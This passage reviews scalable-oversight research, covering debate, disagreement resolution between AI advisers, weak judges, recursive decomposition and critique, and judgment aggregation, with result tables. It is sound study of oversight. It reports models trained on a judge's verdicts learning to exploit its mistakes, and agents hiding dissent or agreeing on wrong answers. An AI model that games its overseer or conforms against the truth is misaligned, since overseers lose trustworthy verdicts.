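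The earlier evidence for debate was discouraging. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong. Debate did better on all nine tasks. But it clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. When everyone had the same information, debate helped little or not at all.

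### Advisers who look for the crux

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the contest with a joint search for the crux. They put multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam) to pairs of models, and kept the 620 on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the advisers on 367 of these, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking on the other 253. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker and got about 20% right on their own.

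The method, called disagreement resolution, works as follows:

1. Each adviser reads the other's answer and reasoning.
2. It lists every specific conflict between the two and says whose argument is stronger on each.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. The advisers repeat this until they agree, for at most five rounds.
5. The judge gives the final answer, and may overrule them.

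One question was to find the key intermediate result in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. GPT-4o answered 6, the sum of the two threes, and supported this with 3 × 7 + 3 = 24. Claude answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The crux is whether GPT-4o's calculation uses all four numbers. A judge who can't solve the puzzle can still see that it leaves out a seven.

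Jiang and colleagues compared the method with debate, in which both advisers had to defend their first answers for five rounds, and with separate explanations, in which neither adviser saw the other's argument.

| Advisers | Stronger adviser alone | Separate explanations | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
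| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and test. Its advantage over separate explanations came entirely from the second pair of advisers. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, the judges did better when neither adviser saw the other's arguments.

### How much the judge contributed

Exactly one adviser was right on each question, so picking an adviser at random would have scored 50%. Debate therefore narrowed the options to two but, on average, did not help the judges choose between them. Always following the stronger adviser would have scored 64.6%, also better than disagreement resolution. An organisation could have used that rule, since Claude and Kimi were the stronger advisers on all three tests.

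The discussions did contain some information about which adviser was right. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a subset in which each adviser was right about half the time, so always following one of them would score about 50%. Across the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o and Claude, where disagreement resolution scored only about 35%. On those questions, the two models tended to persuade each other of the wrong answer.

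The judge had little to do with any of this. Jiang and colleagues show that its accuracy is roughly

T + qN,

where T is the share of discussions that end in agreement on the right answer, N is the share that end without agreement, and q is the judge's accuracy on those. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 607 of the 619 completed discussions ended in agreement, and the judge accepted the shared answer in 605 of them. N was therefore about 2%, so even a perfect judge of the unresolved disputes could have contributed only two points. The judge's overall accuracy implies that at least 215 of the 607 shared answers, more than a third, were wrong.

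An adviser that is good at resolving disputes should give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The following rates come from the shares of moves that Jiang and colleagues report for each model.

| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always switched, whether it was right or wrong. Only Kimi's switching depended much on whether it was right, which probably explains why Kimi's pair did better than the pair's stronger member alone.

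The advisers' stated confidence was little help in detecting when they had agreed on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues converted "high", "medium" and "low" into probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25%, then squared the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Scores were about 0.1 when an adviser ended a round with the right answer and about 0.5 when it ended with the wrong one, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that advisers are well calibrated when they move towards the truth. But a model that always answered "high" would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it was almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong.

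For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the judges on each test by their unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the middle and strongest ones. A capable judge can work out which side of a debate is right, but that ability doesn't help when the judge merely accepts what the advisers agree on.

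The selection of questions also inflates the results of every method in the comparison. Jiang and colleagues used the answer key to exclude disputes in which both advisers were wrong, which an organisation without an answer key cannot do. Such disputes are probably common on Humanity's Last Exam, where the leading models of the time scored roughly 20% to 40%. The advisers cannot reach the right answer in these disputes, because each can only keep its own answer or adopt the other's. All the models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may be better at recognising a good objection.

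### Agreement on a wrong answer

Larger groups also agree on wrong answers after discussion. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three different models answer 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge with up to ten options per question. The models then discussed each question for three more rounds. They initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The share was 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, it was 35.1%.

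The totals imply that at least 1,356 of the 1,963 disputes (69%) ended in agreement on the right answer after discussion. But the models ended up unanimously wrong on 586 questions, 469 of which (80%) had begun as disputes. A trigger based on the first answers would have sent all 469 for further work, while one based on the final answers would have sent none. This supports the loop's rule of collecting verdicts before any discussion.

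Numerical probabilities can reveal some of the errors that models agree on. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the three models gave each option. Sending a question to a person whenever the top option averaged below 95% would have caught 79.4% of the wrong agreements. It would also have caught 26.8% of the right ones, or about two unnecessary checks for each error found. A more elaborate rule with a statistical guarantee did about as well overall but was useless in law, where it flagged 97.5% of the wrong agreements and 95.9% of the right ones.

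Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical explanation of when a group corrects itself. Suppose most of a group of AI agents have the wrong answer. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees hides its view with probability c and repeats the majority's answer. Having repeated it, the agent comes to hold that answer privately with probability a. Agents that state their own view may reconsider when they see dissent, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. The correct minority grows if

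(1 − c)γ > ca, which means c < γ / (γ + a).

For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55, so the minority can persuade the others only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models on puzzles in which each agent had only some of the clues. They measured a model's private answer by asking it separately and telling it that nobody would see the reply. Discussion helped less the further a group was above its threshold. Agents hid their disagreement less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. When the researchers forced every agent to hide its disagreement, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared, but forcing every agent to speak up helped only one of the four models they tried. Models that reason at length before answering often voiced their dissent,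 but they also adopted the majority's answer easily and tended to share only the evidence for their own answer.

The threshold applies only when each agent can see at least three others, so it does not explain why two advisers settle on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues instructed one adviser at a time to seek agreement or resist it. On the 126 GPQA questions for GPT-4o and Claude, this changed the number of right answers by at most one.

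### The first objection and later rounds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which neither debater has to defend a view it rejects. A strong model, the proposer, answers a question. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Both then make another statement, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. For comparison, the judge also saw the proposer argue for its answer without a critic. The questions were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids.

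The experiments scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. A review of the transcripts also measured how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
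|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before, so the critic did more than make judges stricter in general.

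Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairs are too few to tell which condition matters more. A judge's ability to solve the problems predicted poorly whether it would benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles and benefited, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and did not.

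The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the gain. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later statements, the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions. Once a critic has named an input on which a program fails, the judge can run through that case without further argument. The judges who benefited came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The judge's checking would matter more if the critic were trying to mislead it.

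Later rounds may be more useful when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, because the model then learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics and rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model won increasing approval while its answers got worse. Training the same model as a critic too raised its best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and accuracy stayed near that level for much longer. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a round in which the model replied to the criticism made up for this.

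In early runs without a word limit, the critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

### Human judges

People may respond to arguments differently than weak AI models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange about them, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

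Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate persuaded many people to give up a false belief, and the improvement is statistically significant. But 53 of 92 is not clearly better than a coin toss, so debate did not make them reliable judges.

Combining independent judgements helped more than discussing them. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read a debate and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When people discussed the debate with other judges, their accuracy was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. Confidence also helped predict who was right. People who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up little more than a quarter of the sample.

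AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models started with much higher scores than the people, probably because they had seen many of the facts in training, so a debate had less room to raise their scores and more room to lower them.

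Carro and colleagues also assembled panels of AI judges and gave each judge a true or false belief about the topic. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell even when two of the three had started with the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%. Without the consensus requirement, an outnumbered copy gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, an outnumbered judge gave up a right answer less often (18.7%) than a wrong one (25.8%), and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so using different models may not be the only reason for these differences.

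These debates were about obscure facts. The researchers assigned the sides and wrote the statements themselves, without experts to verify them. The results may not carry over to a dispute about a long proof or a large program, where a judge has to follow many steps.

### Matching the argument to the judge

A contested question is worth arguing in finer detail if the judge can check the details. For such a judge, one specific objection from an independent critic is a better first step than several rounds of debate. To find out beforehand whether this is likely to work, an organisation can use questions with known answers to measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, and whether the judge still does its own checking after reading the criticism. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), in an update that added a set of mathematics problems, describes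 the requirement as a capability threshold that the judge has to exceed.

That seems to contradict the finding that disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most, but those judges accepted what the advisers had agreed on and did not have to check anything. An organisation with a judge like that should treat the result as the advisers' verdict, without counting the judge's approval as a second opinion, and compare it with the result of simply following the better adviser.

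In the payment example, an engineer can test the objection about double charges directly. A manager who cannot read the code would learn little from five rounds of argument about the objection and would do better to ask for the test result.

None of these trials had the judge answer the disputed points one at a time. Jiang and colleagues came closest, because their advisers listed every conflict in each round, but the judge gave a single verdict on the whole question. A more direct test of the loop would ask the judge a separate question about each conflict from the first round, when neither adviser had yet changed its answer.

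## When breaking a question down improves the answer

Using disagreement to choose which questions to break down helps only if breaking them down improves the answers. If the engineers who disagree about the payment service answer five smaller questions and combine the answers badly, they may end up less accurate than one reviewer who judged the whole change. Most of the evidence on whether breaking questions down helps comes from experiments in which the sub-questions followed the structure of the task and nobody had disagreed beforehand.

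### When splitting beats a direct answer

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, derive a condition for useful decomposition. A language model splits a problem into w sub-problems, solves each one, and merges the solutions. If a failure at any point spoils the result, the probability of success is

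p<sub>split</sub> × p<sub>merge</sub> × p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>w</sub>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of solving sub-problem i. Decomposition is worthwhile only if this product is larger than p<sub>direct</sub>, the probability of solving the whole problem in one go. No factor can exceed 1, so two requirements follow:

- Splitting and merging must together succeed more often than a direct answer: p<sub>split</sub> × p<sub>merge</sub> > p<sub>direct</sub>.
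- Every sub-problem must be easier than the whole: p<sub>i</sub> > p<sub>direct</sub> for each i.

Meeting both requirements doesn't guarantee a benefit. Suppose an answer needs five sub-answers that are each 95% reliable. All five are right about 77% of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>). If splitting and merging each work 95% of the time, the procedure succeeds about 70% of the time. A reviewer whose direct answers are right 75% of the time meets both requirements and still does better by answering directly. For a reviewer who is right 92% of the time, even perfect sub-answers would not help, because splitting and merging both succeed only about 90% of the time.

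Hard questions are more likely to meet the condition, because direct answers to them are often wrong. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B lists of words and asked it to join one letter from each. They compared splitting the list recursively with reasoning step by step about the whole list. To keep the amount of computation similar, they let the model reason about the whole list several times and pick its most consistent answer. When the prompt contained worked examples of the same task, splitting began to do better somewhere between 20 and 50 words. With examples from other tasks, it did so between 10 and 20 words. On a harder task, replacing each word with its length and reversing the list, it did so between five and seven words.

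These tasks are unusually easy to split because half a list of words is a smaller version of the same problem. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, are harder to split.

The formula also assumes that merging can't repair a bad sub-answer, but sometimes it can. The researchers told the model that it could fix mistakes while merging. It sometimes detected that a sub-problem was missing its data, such as an instruction to reverse a list that didn't include the list, and solved the original problem directly. Decomposition can therefore tolerate some bad sub-answers, but whoever merges the answers needs to be able to do much of the original task.

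### Votes and checks on each step

Voting on each sub-question can offset much of the compounding of errors. If three overseers answer each of the five sub-questions and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 99.3% of the time on each one and about 96% of the time on all five. That takes 15 sub-answers. If a sub-question takes a fifth as long as the whole question, three overseers could each answer the whole question in the same total time. If each is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right only 84% of the time.

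The advantage shrinks when overseers make the same mistakes. If all three share three out of every five errors, voting on each sub-question raises the chance of five right answers from 77% to only about 85%. A check may then work better than another vote. If a checker corrects four out of five wrong sub-answers and leaves the right ones alone, each sub-answer is 99% reliable, and all five are right 95% of the time. In the payment example, one such check is sending a duplicate charge to the provider's test system, which doesn't depend on what the reviewers assumed.

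Neither method improves how the question is broken down. If nobody asked whether the new code writes card numbers to a log, more votes on the retry questions won't reveal whether it does.

### Book summaries and movie reviews

Leike and colleagues presented recursive reward modelling as a research direction in 2018. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, explains that each level in this method relies on feedback from the one below. A mistake by an early assistant could therefore affect all the later ones.

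OpenAI researchers tested a closely related method on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). They used a fixed rule to cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People supervised one summarising task at a time, by writing a summary or choosing the better of two, without having to read the book. The researchers estimated that each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had needed to read it.

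About 5% of the books got a summary as good as one written by a person. The others often left out important details or missed the broader context. One version's summary of Barack Obama's memoir says that somebody called Laura has advanced breast cancer, without explaining who she is. A person who read only that passage might well have approved of mentioning her. The training rewarded each low-level summary on its own merits and not for its usefulness to the summaries above it, so people had good control over the parts but less over how they fitted together.

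The model could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so direct summaries were never a realistic alternative. The experiment therefore shows that decomposition can make supervision possible, and with much less work, but not that it improves a judgement someone could have made directly. Wu and colleagues call it an open question how many natural tasks people can break down.

A trial by Ought (2020) came closer to oversight, because people judged an argument one step at a time. An expert read a Roger Ebert movie review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the combined estimate for any step fell below a threshold, the claim counted as false.

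Judges who saw only the main claim guessed correctly 20 times out of 51, no better than chance. With the best settings that Ought found afterwards, judging the steps separately gave 69% accuracy on 49 claims. Judging the claim from quotations, without sub-claims, gave 65%, so the extra level of decomposition made no clear difference. Under other reasonable settings, the step-by-step accuracy fell to between 55% and 67%. The trial had no group of judges who read the whole review, so it could not show whether to decompose at all.

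At the best settings, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Errors compound in the same way here, because a true claim with four steps has four chances to be rejected. Ought also looked at individual mistakes under a different setting, and found that half of the 12 true claims wrongly rejected there depended on ambiguous or indirect evidence. For example, a review may show that a film is good by describing several scenes, without saying so in any one sentence.

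The method also accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Short quotations also caused problems. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review makes clear that they are older, but the details that show this are scattered across the text and were hard to fit into a short rebuttal. Judges also disagreed widely about single steps, so breaking a question into smaller ones did not by itself produce agreement.

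In these trials, people or a fixed rule did the splitting. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* (2025) instead proposes training a model to divide a task into parts that a weaker model can handle, with a reward when the combined answer is right. One of its open questions is whether sound answers to the parts guarantee a sound combined answer, but it reports no results.

### Criticising the criticism

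Recursive critique doesn't require combining many parts. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), one person read two answers to a question, criticised them and gave a third answer. Another person read two such critiques, criticised them and gave another answer, and so on. The idea is that a critique has already picked out the important steps, so judging it should be easier than judging the original work.

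Thirty-two graduates tried this on 64 school mathematics questions and 64 English reading questions. Each answer or critique took about 15 minutes. A third-level critique builds on six earlier answers and critiques, so a fair comparison is a majority vote among seven people who answer directly.

| Method | Mathematics | English reading |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 66.3% | 49.1% |
| Critique of two answers | 82.5% | 58.1% |
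| Critique of two critiques | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| Third-level critique | 93.8% | 67.2% |
| Majority of seven direct answers | 85.9% | 57.0% |

The third-level critique beat the vote by 8 to 10 points. It beat a majority vote among three second-level critiques by only 2.6 points in mathematics and 4.2 in English, or two to three questions, so most of the benefit had come by the second level.

The results were weaker when people judged AI answers and AI critiques on questions that were too hard for most of them. On harder mathematics, people working alone were right 43.8% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B 63.3%. People who compared two of the model's answers were right 68.8% of the time. Adding a second level raised their accuracy to 70.3%, but adding a third lowered it to 65.6%. The third level lowered accuracy in three of the four tests, though by no more than three questions out of 64.

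Models that criticised their own work gained little. On questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, the kind a disagreement trigger would pick out, Wen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 55.5% of the time. When two critiques conflicted, it was right 55.7% of the time at the second level and 52.3% at the third. When both original answers were wrong, it found the right one about 1% of the time. The models were small and the questions were ones they usually got wrong, but the results suggest that asking the same model to criticise itself again is a poor way to settle a dispute.

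### Direct and decomposed answers from nine models

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether breaking questions down helps stronger models. It tested nine language models on 1,433 questions from six test sets. Each question, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, required several facts, and the models had to answer from memory.

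Every model answered each question in three ways:

1. Directly.
2. With the full list of sub-questions, which it answered in a single reply.
3. One sub-question at a time, without seeing the original question. A final call then combined the answers.

In the example, the sub-questions were which countries founded the union, what their capitals are, and which of those capitals is furthest north. The researchers checked every set of sub-questions by hand, so a bad split could not explain a wrong answer. This fixed p<sub>split</sub> in the condition above at almost 1, which gave decomposition its best chance of improving the answer.

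The table averages the reported accuracy over the six test sets, counting each set equally. The last two columns show the change from the direct answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | All sub-questions at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.8% | +10.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.9% | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.3% | +11.9 | +9.3 |
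| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The six smaller models gained about 10 points on average from breaking questions down. The largest gain was 29.3 points, for Qwen2.5 72B on the Bamboogle question set. The three strongest models gained almost nothing from seeing all the sub-questions together, and did worse when they answered them one at a time. The gains also varied by question set. On HotpotQA, even the smaller models gained at most 4.6 points, and some lost accuracy.

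Sub-questions corrected some answers and made others wrong. One question asked how many more career home runs the 1954 leader in slugging percentage hit than the first African American player in the major leagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct answer, 142, was wrong. With the sub-questions, it named Willie Mays (660) and Jackie Robinson (141) and correctly got 519. Another question asked for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. The model's direct answer, the Wilshire Grand Center, was right. With the sub-questions, it correctly named California but then wrongly chose the Salesforce Tower. Madhwal and colleagues suspect that some right direct answers come from shortcuts that the model can't reproduce step by step.

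Strong models probably do this kind of splitting themselves, so a written list of sub-questions adds little. The list also can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know. Questions with two to five steps may be too easy for splitting to help strong models, so the results don't show that decomposition is useless to them in general. As with the lists of words, a more capable model would probably need help only on longer problems.

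### Decomposition as a second opinion

The strongest models' decomposed answers were no more accurate than their direct answers, but comparing the two revealed many errors. The accuracy and error-detection figures imply that GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from the answer it gave with all the sub-questions on about 280 of the 1,433 questions. The direct answer was wrong on roughly three-quarters of those and about one in six of the rest.

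However, the decomposed answer was a poor replacement, because across these disagreements it corrected about as many direct answers as it made wrong. Madhwal and colleagues report that both answers were wrong in about 67% of the disagreements for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though their other figures for GPT-5.1 imply a share nearer to half. Adopting the decomposed answer whenever the two differ gives the same results as always using it, which for GPT-5.1 means almost no improvement over direct answers.

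With strong models, then, breaking a question down may be more useful for creating disagreements to investigate than for resolving them. One overseer could judge the whole code change while another works through sub-questions, and the company would investigate if their verdicts differed. If both verdicts may well be wrong, the investigation should bring in a new source of evidence, such as a test, a document or an expert.

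Disagreement between the direct and decomposed answers misses many errors, since nearly half of GPT-5.1's roughly 400 wrong direct answers matched the decomposed ones. The ratio the researchers emphasise makes disagreement look like a stronger signal than it is. On one test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 times as many correct answers where the two answers agreed as where they disagreed, but they agreed on 93% of the questions, which accounts for much of the ratio.

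Asking the model whether it was sure of its answer was a weaker check than comparing its direct and decomposed answers, but it caught different mistakes. Averaged over the six sets, its AUROC for finding GPT-5.1's wrong answers was 0.67, compared with 0.73 for disagreement between the two answers. Flagging an answer if either the model was unsure or the two answers disagreed gave 0.76. Asking the model used 1.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) in total as a direct answer alone, while comparing the two answers used 5.6 times as many.

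Repeated sampling is the more serious alternative, since it takes about as much computation (6.5 times a direct answer) and needs no sub-questions. Madhwal and colleagues compared the two methods on three of the test sets, scoring repeated sampling by how many of seven answers matched. Decomposition had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B (0.81 against 0.65) and was slightly ahead for two Qwen models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, repeated sampling was ahead by 0.76 to 0.73. Decomposition is therefore less clearly useful as a second opinion for the models that benefit least from it in other ways.

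An organisation would also have to write the sub-questions. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5 72B to write them, 103 of the 120 splits they checked were valid, or 86%. If p<sub>split</sub> is about 0.86, decomposition can't improve on direct answers that are right more than 86% of the time. A bad split would also create disagreements unrelated to the answer.

### Splitting only after a failed attempt

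Breaking a question down can help more when the sub-questions lead to new information or new actions. Several systems try the task directly first and break it down only if that attempt seems to fail. The proposed loop is similar, but it breaks a question down when overseers disagree rather than when one model has low confidence.

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system for agents that act in simulated environments. One model tries the whole task and reports whether it succeeded. If it reports failure, a planner breaks the task into a few steps, usually three to five, and the system handles each step the same way, down to a fixed depth. The planner also specifies whether every step must succeed or whether one is enough. For example, one success is enough when an agent looks for a mug on the counter or in the cabinet, so each extra place to look raises the chance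 of success, whereas an extra required step would lower it.

The tests were household tasks in ALFWorld, purchases on a mock shopping site called WebShop, and crafting in TextCraft, a game in which players may have to make an object's ingredients before they can make the object. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-3.5 completed.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
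| No separate plan | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Fixed plan at the start | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Retry the whole task with notes on earlier failures | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| Split after failure (ADaPT) | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

On WebShop, making a plan for every task was worse than making none. ADaPT gained more from splitting tasks than the retry method gained from further attempts, with about as many model calls. The comparison with the fixed plan favours ADaPT, because the fixed plan could not continue after a failed step and so often used fewer calls.

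The system also split harder tasks further. On TextCraft objects with two levels of ingredients, success rose from 26.9% to 78.2%, and the successful runs used 1.9 levels of splitting on average. With three levels of ingredients, success rose from 1.8% to 38.7%, and the successful runs averaged 2.8 levels of splitting. GPT-4 gained up to 37 points from the method, so a stronger model can still benefit a great deal when it can't do a task in one attempt.

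*PruneRAG* (Jiao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter trigger for questions that require searching. The model searches Wikipedia and decides whether it has enough evidence to answer. If it does, the system accepts its answer only if the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to each token of the answer is at least 0.95. Otherwise the model splits the question in two, and the system searches separately for each half. If the model can't split the question, the system searches for the key names in it.

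The researchers also tested two other versions, one that always splits the question and one that removes only the 0.95 threshold. These results are for Qwen3-8B on three sets of questions that need several facts, with the average number of searches in brackets.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search and a direct answer | 49.0% (1) | 23.2% (1) | 10.8% (1) |
| Always split | 42.0% (5.3) | 32.0% (4.6) | 15.2% (5.8) |
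| Split when needed | 56.6% (2.0) | 41.2% (3.4) | 17.6% (3.3) |
| Split when needed, no threshold | 53.4% (1.9) | 39.6% (3.3) | 16.2% (3.2) |

Splitting every question gave better results than answering directly on two datasets but worse results on HotpotQA, despite five times as many searches. Splitting only when needed worked better than always splitting on all three datasets and used fewer resources. One reason is that the extra sub-questions made the evidence harder to combine. On HotpotQA, when the always-split version found every document it needed, it answered wrongly 43% of the time, compared with 23% for the selective version.

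Most of the improvement came from letting the model stop when it judged its evidence sufficient. The probability threshold added only 1.4 to 3.2 points, and this result is slightly inflated because the threshold of 0.95 was chosen for working best on the same HotpotQA and 2WikiQA questions used to measure the gain. With Qwen3-8B, PruneRAG took 2.3 seconds per question, compared with 0.8 for a single search. Jiao and colleagues report that it was on average 4.9 times as fast as other methods that search repeatedly.

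Agreement among several answers can also decide what to split. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable a long text is by comparing each sentence in it with four other answers from the same model. If the other answers mostly neither support nor contradict a sentence but lean one way, the system breaks it into separate facts and checks each one. If they don't lean either way, it ignores the sentence as irrelevant. This took about 60% less time than splitting every sentence, and the resulting scores usually tracked factual accuracy better. A sentence that the other answers clearly contradict stays whole and gets a high uncertainty score. The loop would instead decompose that sentence first, but *AGSC* only measures uncertainty, and a clear contradiction is enough for that.

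ADaPT and PruneRAG both miss failures that the model doesn't recognise. This matters less in ADaPT's games, because the environment reports whether an action worked. Prasad and colleagues warn that question answering may require better ways for a model to evaluate itself. Reviewers of a code change get no such report until somebody runs the code. A split verdict among them could signal that a direct attempt has failed, but only on questions where at least one reviewer sees the problem.

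## Combining sub-answers into a verdict

After the overseers judge the parts of a contested question, someone has to combine their answers into a single verdict. Different reasonable rules for doing this can produce opposite verdicts from the same answers.

Imagine three overseers judging a code change that is safe only if it handles inputs correctly and leaks no data.

| | Handles inputs correctly? | Leaks no data? | Safe? |
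|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Overseer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Overseer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The panel votes two to one that the change is unsafe. It also votes two to one that the change handles inputs correctly and two to one that it leaks no data, which together would make it safe. No overseer has made a logical mistake, because each overseer's verdict follows from their own answers. Splitting the question hasn't reduced the disagreement, since each part also divides the panel two to one.

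The philosophers List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where several judges may have to decide both whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it.

In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The purchase makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and the staff can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase, even though a majority accepts each condition. An organisation that breaks down every question could therefore overturn even a unanimous verdict by counting votes on the parts. Breaking down only the questions with split verdicts avoids this case, but not the one in the table.

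### What each rule gives up

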